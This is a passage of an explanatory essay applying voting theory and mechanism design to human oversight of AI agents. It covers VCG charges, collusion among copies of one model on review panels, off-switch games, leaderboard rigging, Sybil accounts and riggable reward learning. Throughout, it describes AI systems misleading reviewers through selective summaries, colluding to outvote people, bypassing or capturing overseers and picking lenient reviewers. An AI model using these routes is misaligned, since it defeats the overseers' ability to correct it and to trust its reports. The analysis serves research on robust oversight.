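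Honest demonstrations also reveal only people's favourites. If two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle action has the highest total value, but neither would demonstrate it. The paper therefore proposes that the robot work with each person repeatedly and reward each action only the first time that person chooses it. Impatient people then choose actions in order of preference. A person's first choice gets one point, their second half a point and their third a third of a point. Half the time, the robot picks an action with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it gives every action the same chance. The best possible total reward is at most a constant times √(M log M) times this method's average total reward, where M here is the number of actions.

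### What went wrong with Tay

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned to converse from tweets. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its conversation. Fickinger and colleagues identify three problems. First, the people training Tay knew they could manipulate it. Second, its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users mostly wanted entertainment. Third, the pranksters wanted something different from other users, and they gained influence by sending huge numbers of extreme messages.

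The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That is plausible for pranks, but in the mathematical model only false demonstrations are costly, because an honest one is what the person would have done anyway. On a work account, any message the employer dislikes is costly, whether or not it is sincere. An engineer who honestly believes that their manager's agent is unsafe might keep quiet for the same reason a prankster would.

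### Charging people for their effect on others

A charge can make lying unprofitable even if no one detects the lie. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, reviewers state how much each outcome is worth to them in money, and the channel picks the outcome with the highest total. Each reviewer then pays the value that the others lose because that reviewer takes part, as lecture slides by Nisarg Shah explain.

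The table gives an example in thousands of dollars. Pause wins with a total of 9.

| | Continue | Pause | Roll back | Payment | Value of pause minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Without Ben, continue would win, and Ann and Cara would get a total of 8 from it. They get only 5 from pause, so Ben pays the difference of 3. Ann pays nothing because pause would still win without her. According to the University of British Columbia's *The VCG Mechanism*, reviewers who don't affect the outcome never pay.

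Ann could make continue win by claiming that it is worth 9 to her. Ben and Cara would then together get 1 instead of the 7 they get from pause, so Ann would pay 6. Her net benefit would be 7 − 6 = 1, less than the 2 she gets by reporting honestly. In general, a reviewer's net benefit is their own value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount that they cannot influence. If they report honestly, the channel chooses the option that maximises that sum.

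VCG avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by restricting preferences. It assumes that everyone can put a price on each outcome and that a dollar matters equally to everyone. Fickinger and colleagues doubt a similar assumption in schemes where voters pay to express stronger preferences, because when wealth is unequal, it is hard to link what people are willing to pay to how much they benefit.

Reviewers can also defeat the charges by working together. Suppose continue is worth 20 to Ann instead of 7, so it should win by 21 to 9. If Ben and Cara both claim that pause is worth 30 to them, pause wins. Neither pays anything, because pause would still win if either of them were absent.

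### Charges in model training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups of customers, such as hospitals with different specialisms. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

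Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. If a group gives every response some positive value but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating the value of the response it likes least, because training then makes that response less likely. Sun and colleagues proved that a version of the VCG payment removes the incentive to do this or to exaggerate the group's size. If the company's measurement of each reward is off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

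To calculate a group's payment, the company needs to know what model it would have trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. The company can avoid these extra runs by reusing checkpoints saved during the main run, but it then loses the strict guarantee. Shorter extra runs preserve the guarantee, but the company may have to pay a group.

The researchers tested the payments with Llama 2 7B models and two simulated groups, one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. They also ran a version of the test on summaries. A group that exaggerated got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than it gained, so honesty was best in every case they reported. They chose the best model from a small set of blends instead of training a new one for each report, and no human customers took part.

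Most people cannot write down a reward model or price every outcome. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates VCG payments from pairwise comparisons. Its example is an electricity grid that pays households to shift their consumption. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons it answers. The median algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues has a similar rate, but it only works if the model can vary each feature independently. Landolt and colleagues instead need payments, and they must assume they know how noisy each household's choices are, because otherwise they could not infer from comparisons how much money a preference is worth.

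### Weighting reviewers by past accuracy

A channel can also make inaccurate reviewers pay with their influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a model that developers update in rounds. Labelers report the probability that one response is better than another, and the developers train on a weighted average. Customers' experience later shows which response was better, and each labeler's weight changes as follows:

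new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

Suppose a labeler believes the probability is 0.7. An honest report has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.3. With α = 0.1 and one such question per round, an honest labeler can expect about 2.5 times as much weight after 100 rounds as one who always exaggerates.

Whether workers can gain from false reports depends on the exact formula for their weights. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, which extends this work, gives an example in which a worker gets a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting it honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8. Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with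 squared error, also rewards exaggeration. Another common method estimates the right answer from the workers' reports, so workers can gain by siding with the majority.

Hao and Duan proved that their formula makes honesty optimal, but they assume that labelers want weight for its own sake. Under this assumption, labelers have a reason to lie even when the median is used, because they try to guess which report will be in the middle. Labelers who care about the result may still gain by exaggerating to pull the average their way, as in the earlier rating example, and in the last round they have no future weight to lose.

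The formula also needs a right answer to compare reports against. In the 2024 paper, that answer is the customers' verdict, and the model assumes each labeler's preference is also their belief about that verdict. But the two can differ, and a labeler who disagrees with most customers gains influence by predicting what they will like. In the earlier college-admissions example, labelers who thought the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant would lose influence if mostly well-off customers judged the answers.

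The 2026 extension covers only questions of fact that can be checked later, such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors can detect. If this check is wrong with probability at most ε, a worker's best report is still within ε of their true belief. In a test with GPT-2 models that learned to detect whether a radio channel was busy, the method beat all the alternatives tried. The workers' beliefs came from a dataset of radio measurements, so the test does not show how people would respond. According to the paper, such checks are also unavailable in generic crowdsourcing.

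An incident panel would often lack it too. If the panel lets an agent continue, everyone may later see whether it caused damage. If the panel stops the agent, nobody learns what would have happened, so the people who voted to stop it may never get credit for being right.

### Scoring without a right answer

Some methods score reviewers against each other when nobody can observe the truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) discusses two of them, peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum. Peer prediction pays people according to how well their reports predict those of others. Its known weakness is that reviewers can also score well by all giving the same answer without looking at the question.

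In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model annotators who choose both how much effort to put in and whether to report truthfully. They define three properties that a good scheme should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, which concerns outcomes where annotators settle on uninformed answers; ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility, which concerns honest reporting; and Effort Competitiveness, which concerns the reward for effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement and, as of 2025, hoped to prove that it has all three properties but had not yet done so.

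*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a different check for unpaid users. The developer shows each user responses from two models, one known to be better, and treats the user's choice as evidence of how carefully they judge. This can identify careless users, but it also counts against someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's answer.

Penalizing reviewers for lying also presupposes that they have a true opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have none and construct an answer on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Giving such annotators less weight can therefore change a model's training substantially, even if none of them lied.

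### Reviewers with little at stake

A hired labeler may never use the model they help to train, so they have little reason to distort its behaviour but also little direct stake in labeling honestly. Labelers who are paid per label are mainly tempted to answer quickly, which is why Manyika and colleagues include effort in their model. VCG charges suit the paying customers in Sun and colleagues' example better than they suit hired labelers, who expect to receive money.

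Charges could also discourage people from raising an alarm. Suppose Ann notices that an agent is leaking customer data. Stopping it is worth 1 to her personally, and continuing is worth 4 each to Ben and Cara. Under VCG, the agent continues, because the customers' losses don't count unless they are on the panel. If Ann reports a value of 20 to reflect those losses, the agent stops and she has to pay 8. An ordinary vote between stopping and continuing already gives reviewers no reason to lie, so adding a charge would deter alarms without improving reviewers' incentives to be honest.

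None of these costs falls on an AI system that sways the reviewers. If a misleading incident summary convinces Ben that a pause is worth 4 to him, his report of 4 is honest, and VCG charges him, not the system that wrote the summary, for the report's effect on Ann and Cara.

Designers may be able to penalize AI systems directly for false reports. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that rewards for AI agents, unlike payments to people, need not cost money and have no upper limit. In one of their models, a designer scores each agent on how well its report predicts the other agents' reports, and makes the rewards large enough to outweigh anything else the agents want. If agents with different aims or abilities also have different beliefs about one another, the designer can then obtain any outcome the agents can produce. This result depends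 on fine details of those beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark and note that present AI agents may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

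## When the AI system influences the voters instead of voting

Theorems about voting require only that a reviewer have preferences and send a report, so they apply to an AI system that votes just as they apply to a person. They don't constrain a system that only writes the incident summary, drafts the options or picks the reviewers, because it sends no report.

Strategyproofness takes each reviewer's preferences as given. If a system changes a reviewer's mind, the reviewer reports the new preferences honestly, and the rule is as strategyproof as before.

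### Copies of one model on a panel

A developer who needs several AI graders can run one model several times. Copies that receive the same information will tend to send the same report without communicating, so they can act as a coalition. Strategyproofness covers only a voter who misreports alone. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) uses a stronger condition for coalitions. A rule is *group strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport jointly to get an outcome that every member prefers. A dictatorial rule meets this condition, because any coalition that changes the outcome must include the dictator, who already gets their favourite outcome by reporting truthfully.

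The Borda count fails it even in some profiles where no single reviewer can gain. For example, six people on a panel of nine rank continue first, pause second and roll back third. The other three members are copies of one model, and they rank pause first, continue second and roll back third. Ties go to the more cautious option.

| Copies that falsely rank continue last | Continue | Pause | Roll back | Winner |
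|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12 | 0 | Continue |
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 1 | Continue |
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 2 | Continue |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 | Pause |

An audit that tried one false report at a time would find nothing wrong here, yet the three copies together can overrule six people.

Under a strategyproof rule, copies with identical preferences gain nothing by lying together. If they switch from honest to false reports one at a time, no switch can produce an outcome that the switching copy ranks higher than the one before. All the copies share that ranking, so they can't prefer the final outcome to the one they would get by all reporting honestly.

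Graders with different aims are harder to guard against because they can trade votes, but some strategyproof rules withstand this too. With two outcomes and a finite number of voters, individual and group strategyproofness coincide, according to *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (2020), so a stop panel is safe from such trades. Arribillaga and colleagues note that this also holds for single-peaked preferences, which covers the median time limit. Separate votes on permissions are not protected, as we saw earlier with the package that every reviewer disliked.

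*Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) finds a similar gap for rules that choose an interval, such as the hours during which an agent may run. With an odd number of reviewers, a median rule is efficient, treats reviewers alike and is strategyproof, but with two or more reviewers, no rule that has the first two properties is also group strategyproof.

Colluders can also defeat VCG charges, as Ben and Cara did earlier. *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) argues that colluders cannot trust each other under its own variant of VCG, because each one's best report is always the honest one. This argument is weaker when the colluders are copies of one model and can predict each other's reports.

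A coalition also has to work out which lie to tell. Arribillaga and colleagues call a joint lie obvious if the coalition's members can recognise the advantage just from knowing which outcomes their reports leave possible. For example, in a plurality vote among nine graders, three copies of one model rank "continue" first, "pause" second and "roll back" last, while two copies of another rank "pause" first, "continue" second and "roll back" last. If these five vote honestly, "roll back", their last choice, can still win with the other four votes. They can prevent this by all voting for "continue", which is then certain to win.

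Under any rule that always elects an option most reviewers rank first, the smallest coalition with an obvious joint lie is a bare majority, provided the panel is odd and there are three or more options. On a panel of nine, no group of four reviewers has an obvious joint lie, but some group of five does. A less familiar rule requires a larger coalition. If one designated reviewer decides unless all eight others agree on a different option, no coalition of seven or fewer has an obvious joint lie.

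Five copies with the same ranking decide every question under majority voting by reporting honestly. Group strategyproofness doesn't limit how many seats one model may hold.

### One overseer

A channel with a single overseer is a dictatorial rule. It is strategyproof and group strategyproof, but whoever sways that one person controls the outcome.

The best-known model of such a channel comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which analyses when a system would leave the decision to the overseer. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise the human's benefit but is unsure of U.

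Suppose the value U of the robot's plan is 10 with probability 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows U stops it in the bad cases, so waiting is worth 6 on average. If the human instead chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better to act at once when e is above 40%. A robot that is certain its plan is good has a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake.

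*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Without that assumption, even a robot that assists a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Allowing limited communication can make the robot defer to the human less.

In both games the robot and the human want the same thing. A system rewarded only for finishing its task may also wait for approval, as long as it writes the message the human reads. If an honest message would win approval 40% of the time and a misleading one 90%, the system does better to mislead, and the log will still record that it asked and a human agreed.

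*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses this by giving a system five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In a one-step version of the game, an ideal system with these priorities always waits for the human and never lies. But truthfulness here requires only that every sentence the system utters is true. A summary could meet that standard and still leave out the one log entry that would have made the overseer stop the agent.

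Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that good intentions towards people in general give overseers little protection. Suppose a system maximises the total welfare of a million people, five of whom hold the override. Even if capturing those five destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.0005%, so the system would gain if uninterrupted work raised the total by more than that. The calculation assumes that everyone's welfare counts equally, that only the overseers lose when oversight becomes a formality, and that the system doesn't expect overseers to catch its mistakes. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how often real systems hold their goals so firmly.

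### Paying or persuading voters

Election researchers distinguish outside influence from *manipulation*, a word they use only for voters who misreport their preferences. *Control* means that whoever runs the election adds or removes options or voters, and *bribery* means that an outsider gets voters to change their votes.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) ask in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* whether an outsider can make a chosen option win by changing at most k votes. In another version, each voter has a price and the outsider has a budget. The mathematics doesn't require the payments to be in money, so a price can also represent the effort of persuading a voter.

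The difficulty of the calculation depends on the voting rule and on whether voters have weights and prices. Under plurality with weighted voters, an efficient algorithm finds the answer, but the problem becomes NP-complete once the voters also have prices. An example with two options shows why. Suppose all reviewers vote to stop, each one's price equals their weight, and a tie lets the agent continue. An outsider whose budget is half the total price must then find reviewers who hold exactly half the weight, which is the number-splitting problem that a coalition with unequal weights faced earlier. Under approval voting, a voter can easily find a useful false report, but bribery is NP-complete.

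A reviewer who won't rank roll back first may still agree to move it from third place to second. *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) models such partial changes by putting a price on each swap of two neighbouring options on a ballot. The minimum cost of turning one ranking into another is the sum of the prices for all pairs whose order differs. In *shift bribery*, the outsider can only move a favoured option upwards, which the paper compares to campaigning for it.

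The panel of five shows how the voting rule affects the campaign. Three reviewers rank the options in the order continue, pause, roll back, and two rank them pause, continue, roll back. An outsider wants roll back to win, and ties are broken in its favor. Moving roll back from third place to second costs 1 per reviewer, and moving it from second to first costs x, where x is at least 1.

- Under plurality, the outsider must win over two reviewers completely, at a cost of 2 + 2x.
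- Under Borda, it is enough to move roll back to first on one ballot and to second on three others, at a cost of 4 + x. Each option then has 5 points.

If x is above 2, so that full conversions take a lot of effort, Borda is easier to sway. Four small changes of mind produce most of the effect, and every reviewer votes honestly.

Elkind and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find the cheapest set of swaps whenever the number of options is fixed, the winner is easy to compute and the rule treats voters alike. Most of their other results are NP-completeness proofs. As with false reports, this hardness does not protect a small panel, because nine reviewers form only 512 possible groups and a program can calculate the cost of each.

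A campaign can also backfire. *How Hard is Safe Bribery?* (Karia, Mallick and Dey, 2022) gives an example, adapted here with actions in place of letters. Ten people vote to continue, eight to roll back and four to pause. An outsider who prefers pausing, then continuing, then rolling back persuades six of the ten to switch to pause, but only three do. Continue and pause then have seven votes each, and roll back, the outsider's least preferred option, wins with eight. Finding a campaign that cannot backfire is easy under plurality but NP-hard under Borda, Copeland and maximin when the number of options can grow. In a two-way vote between stopping and continuing, the result stays the same if too few voters switch.

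### Choosing the options and the questions

An outsider can influence a vote without changing anyone's mind, by controlling what people vote on. As the voting-order example showed, whoever orders a series of pairwise votes can sometimes obtain any result. Most of the data on this kind of control comes from public rankings of language models. On sites such as Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a user types a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as developers do for reward models, so its rankings share the weaknesses of the Borda count.

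Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several attacks on more than 100,000 recorded votes covering 55 models. To raise model A above model B, an attacker can enter copies of a third model that usually loses to A but beats B. Ten copies raised one model from 19th place to 4th, though most gains were between one and seven places. An attacker can also write prompts only in a language that A handles unusually well, then vote sincerely for the better response. Combined with false votes, these attacks raised a model by up to 45 places.

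*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a producer can benefit from submitting copies of its own model, even if all users judge by the same standard. Each copy gets its own random sample of votes, and the producer benefits from the copy with the luckiest sample. Luck matters because the contests are close. When the paper was written, the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time.

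Their remedy asks producers to rank their own models. If the votes contradict a producer's ranking, those models all receive the lowest of their scores, which cancels the benefit of a lucky copy. The most a producer can then gain by deviating from entering each distinct model once shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. This makes the system approximately strategyproof for the people who supply the options. The theory can therefore cover outsiders, but only if the designer models them as players with a defined set of moves.

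Producers have also chosen which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test many model variants privately and release only the best score. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

### Reviewers who do not exist

In a *Sybil attack*, one actor registers many false identities and uses them to influence a process that counts participants. AI agents make this easy. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 90 agents each. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model it was testing had created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

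False identities already distort some live rating systems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a blockchain standard under which reviewers rate AI agents, and flagged feedback that appeared to come from coordinated accounts. With that feedback removed, 78% of the affected agents on one blockchain and 87% on another had no valid feedback left.

For votes on language models, the evidence comes from simulated attacks. An attacker must first work out which anonymous model wrote a response. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models tested, using little more than word counts. Moving the second-placed model to first would have taken about 700 false votes, but the attacker would have had to submit about 45,000 prompts to be shown the right models often enough.

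*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an attacker to waste fewer prompts. All the models' scores are fitted together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's rank. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 false votes raised the target by about ten places on average when the attacker voted on every pair, and by four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target.

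Detecting suspicious users works less well against someone with many accounts. Min and colleagues therefore tried discarding individual votes that contradicted past win rates, but even with their strictest filter, the promoted model still rose at least six places. The developers of Chatbot Arena, who worked with the first team on defences such as logins, said in early 2025 that they knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

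### Whose values count

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) considers AI systems designed to follow a society's combined values. Baum argues that research on social choice has focused too much on tactical voting, which is only one way to bias the result. The result also depends on whose values count, how they are measured, and how they are combined. Designers can bias it by including only their allies, asking loaded questions, or weighting the answers to suit themselves, much as politicians draw electoral districts to their advantage. Society's combined values cannot settle these choices, because the choices determine what the combined values are.

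The same opportunities for manipulation exist after the rules are fixed. If AI systems ever count as members of society, someone could dominate the result by copying software onto new hardware. A single attack could also change the values of every copy at once. Baum suggests this vulnerability might be a reason to deny AI systems a say.

Baum's historical parallels include voter suppression and genocide. He lists possible attacks without estimating how likely they are, and acknowledges that few AI systems worked this way in 2024. An incident panel involves the same decisions on a smaller scale, since somebody chooses its members and words its questions. If the agent under review does this, it can bias the result before anyone votes.

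Influence is not always harmful, and Baum deliberately defines manipulation to include ethics teaching and honest argument. For example, a system can change votes by truthfully warning a panel about a failing backup. A channel that blocked all influence would also block such warnings, so designers need a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that this standard has to come from outside the vote.

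### Nine reviewers split six to three

Six of nine reviewers want to stop an agent, and three want it to continue. The agent's summary of the incident could change some minds. The table compares four rules, all strategyproof for this question. It assumes that the summary reaches every reviewer who wants to stop, that it sways each of them independently with the same probability, and that nobody else changes their mind.

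| Rule | Reviewers the system must sway | Chance of continuing if each is swayed with probability 10% | With probability 30% | Effect of fake reviewers who vote to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 2 | 11% | 58% | Four are enough |
| One overseer, who wants to stop | 1 | 10% | 30% | None |
| Random ballot | Each adds 1/9 to the odds | 40% | 53% | Four raise the odds from 33% to 54% |
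| Stop if any three ask | 4 | 0.1% | 7% | None |

Under majority voting, the system must sway two people instead of one, but it can try all six who want to stop. Once each attempt succeeds more than about 8% of the time, this panel is easier to sway than a single overseer who wants to stop. If one misleading sentence convinces either everybody or nobody, the two rules are equally vulnerable. A single overseer might also have been one of the three who already wanted to continue, in which case the system would not need to sway anyone.

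The rule that stops the agent when any three reviewers request it resists this influence best, but it also makes a harmless agent easier to halt. A competitor could halt one by swaying or inventing only three reviewers.

Under a random ballot, if the channel draws the reviewer after everyone has read the summary, each person the system sways adds 1/9 to the chance of continuing. If the system learns the reviewer's name first, it can concentrate on that person, and the channel has the same weakness as a single overseer.

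These rules give nobody a reason to lie, yet at a 30% success rate the chance that influence or luck lets the agent continue ranges from 7% to 58%. Conversely, a rule that gives voters a reason to lie, such as the Borda count, can resist outside influence well. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats benchmark tasks as voters and measures how many of them a developer must improve on to change a model's rank. Ranking by mean win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count, required improvements on a broader set of tasks and so made rigging harder. A designer therefore has to check for strategyproofness and resistance to outside influence separately.

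An operator can test whether strategic reports or outside influence matters more in a given channel. To look for strategic reports, the operator can ask reviewers to judge past incidents, where their answers change nothing, and compare those answers with their votes on similar live cases. A consistent gap suggests that reviewers are voting tactically, especially if it appears when they know how their colleagues are leaning. To look for outside influence, the operator can give a random half of the reviewers the system's summary and the other half a summary that an independent engineer wrote from the same logs. If the halves vote differently, the system's wording or selection of facts is changing the result. The operator can also change who drafts the options, or recount the votes without accounts that nobody can trace to a person.

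If live votes match the answers given when nothing is at stake but depend on who wrote the summary, a better voting rule will not help, and reviewers need their own access to the logs. If votes differ from those answers no matter who writes the summary, the first thing to look at is the voting rule. A system that recognises the summary test may write a fair summary just for the test, so the operator should run it on ordinary incidents and not announce which ones.

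## When feedback changes because of the system being judged

An AI system can win one vote with a misleading summary. If developers also train the system on those votes, behavior that won approval becomes more common, including behavior that won it by changing reviewers' minds. Voting theory cannot describe this process because it takes people's preferences as given. A separate line of research studies whether a learner can affect what it is about to learn.

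### An agent that picks whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. A reward function here scores whole histories of actions and observations. For each complete history h, a learning process assigns a probability to every candidate reward function R. The agent maximises its expected score under whichever function it ends up with, so it can gain by doing its task well or by ending up with an easier task.

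A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = the sum over environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it will learn on average. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

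Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that only gathers evidence cannot choose which conclusion the evidence will favour on average. Some unriggable processes can be influenced, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.

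Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Similarly, suppose a coding agent can ask either of two reviewers, Ann or Ben, whether its job is to finish quickly or to test thoroughly, and it adopts the answer it gets. Finishing quickly is easy and would earn the agent 10, while testing thoroughly is hard and would earn it 1.

| What the agent knows about the answers | Objective after asking Ann | Objective after asking Ben | Learning process |
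|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Ann will say "quickly" and Ben "thoroughly" | Finish quickly | Test thoroughly | Riggable |

In the first row, either reviewer can tell the agent which objective is correct. In the second, Ann and Ben may disagree, and the agent's objective depends on whom it asks. The agent cannot expect to get the easier job by choosing between them, but it may choose for a bad reason. Armstrong and colleagues simulated this case on a small grid where every step cost 0.1 and one parent's answer counted as correct. The agent asked the other parent, who was closer. It expected to earn 5.2 but earned 2.45 under the correct objective.

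In the third row, the agent asks Ann and gets the easier job. It would do so even if asking her lowered its score by a point under both objectives, since 9 is still more than 1. A riggable process can also make an agent avoid questions. In another simulation, both parents would have named the harder objective, but the agent treated the two objectives as equally likely until it asked someone. It calculated that it would do best by asking nobody and pursuing the easier one.

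Unriggable processes can go badly wrong too. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a point if that side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if its own side loses. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win earns the point, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

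Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, people could tell the agent to pursue the objective they would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still tamper with the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what they would have written. This approach requires people to settle almost everything in advance. The paper concludes that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Letting reviewers correct an agent's goals as it works is such a process.

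### Two conditions for two parties

Strategyproofness concerns the reviewers' incentives, while unriggability concerns the learner's. A procedure can meet either condition without the other.

| Procedure | Can a reviewer gain by lying? | Can the agent steer the result? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks one of nine reviewers, who approves or refuses an action | No | Yes |
| Nine reviewers rank three policies by Borda count before anyone switches the agent on | Yes | No |
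| Nine reviewers vote for or against one policy before anyone switches the agent on | No | No |

In the first row, an agent that knows how every reviewer would answer gets approval whenever at least one of them would give it. This works like a vote in which a single approval is enough, so reviewers have no reason to lie, just as on a stop panel. In the earlier example with one reckless reviewer out of nine, a random ballot approved the dangerous action a ninth of the time, but an agent that picks its own reviewer would get approval every time.

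The last row satisfies both conditions, but only because the reviewers vote before they see the agent do anything. They cannot respond to an incident that the policy does not cover.

Armstrong and colleagues also treat people's answers as part of the environment. The people in their model have no stake in the result and no reason to lie. In voting theory, reviewers do have a stake, but there is no agent that wants to sway them. A designer therefore cannot learn from either condition what happens when reviewers vote tactically and the agent is trying to change their minds.

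### Whose judgment counts after a change of mind

An agent that chooses between Ann and Ben does not change either person's opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system that can. The model includes a variable for the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can alter that state, which determines how the person scores each action.

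In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Whether the system should show him the theories depends on whether his views before or after he became a believer count.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
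| Bob's at each step | Converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Every state of mind he could reach, all of which must prefer the result to inaction | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each either risks rewarding influence the person would not want or is so cautious that the system often can't do anything useful.

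They liken standard RLHF to the second row, because labelers compare responses after reading them. If a response changes a labeler's mind, the labeler scores it according to the changed view. Training can therefore reward the model for flattering, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

The mathematics does not determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's example also fit stories in which the influence seems welcome. A reviewer who becomes more lenient after six months with an agent may have learned that it is reliable, or may have stopped checking. Either way, the reviewer's earlier and later selves disagree, and somebody has to decide which one the channel should follow.

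### Matching feedback to what the reviewer believed

Sometimes a reviewer's values stay the same and they are only mistaken about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and people who thought it had grasped the ball gave it a good rating. Lang and Forré suggest treating such a rating as a judgement of the behaviour the person believed they saw.

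They describe each run of a system by a list of features. The reviewer's rating and the run's true worth to that reviewer are then

- rating = the sum over features of (how strongly the reviewer believes the feature is present) × (its value to the reviewer)
- true worth = the sum over features of (how strongly it is present) × (its value to the reviewer).

Suppose a reviewer values a completed backup at 5 and a leak of customer data at −20. An agent completes the backup and leaks the data, so the run is worth −15. The agent's summary mentions only the backup, and the reviewer gives the run 5. Ordinary training would reward both the backup and the leak. A developer who knew what the reviewer believed would credit the 5 to the backup alone.

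The developer would still not know how bad a leak is. To find out, they need ratings of runs in which the reviewer believed that data had leaked. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the value of every run if the reviewer's beliefs, across everything they see, linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur. But if the system writes every summary and never mentions a leak, the reviewers' ratings are consistent with any value for a leak.

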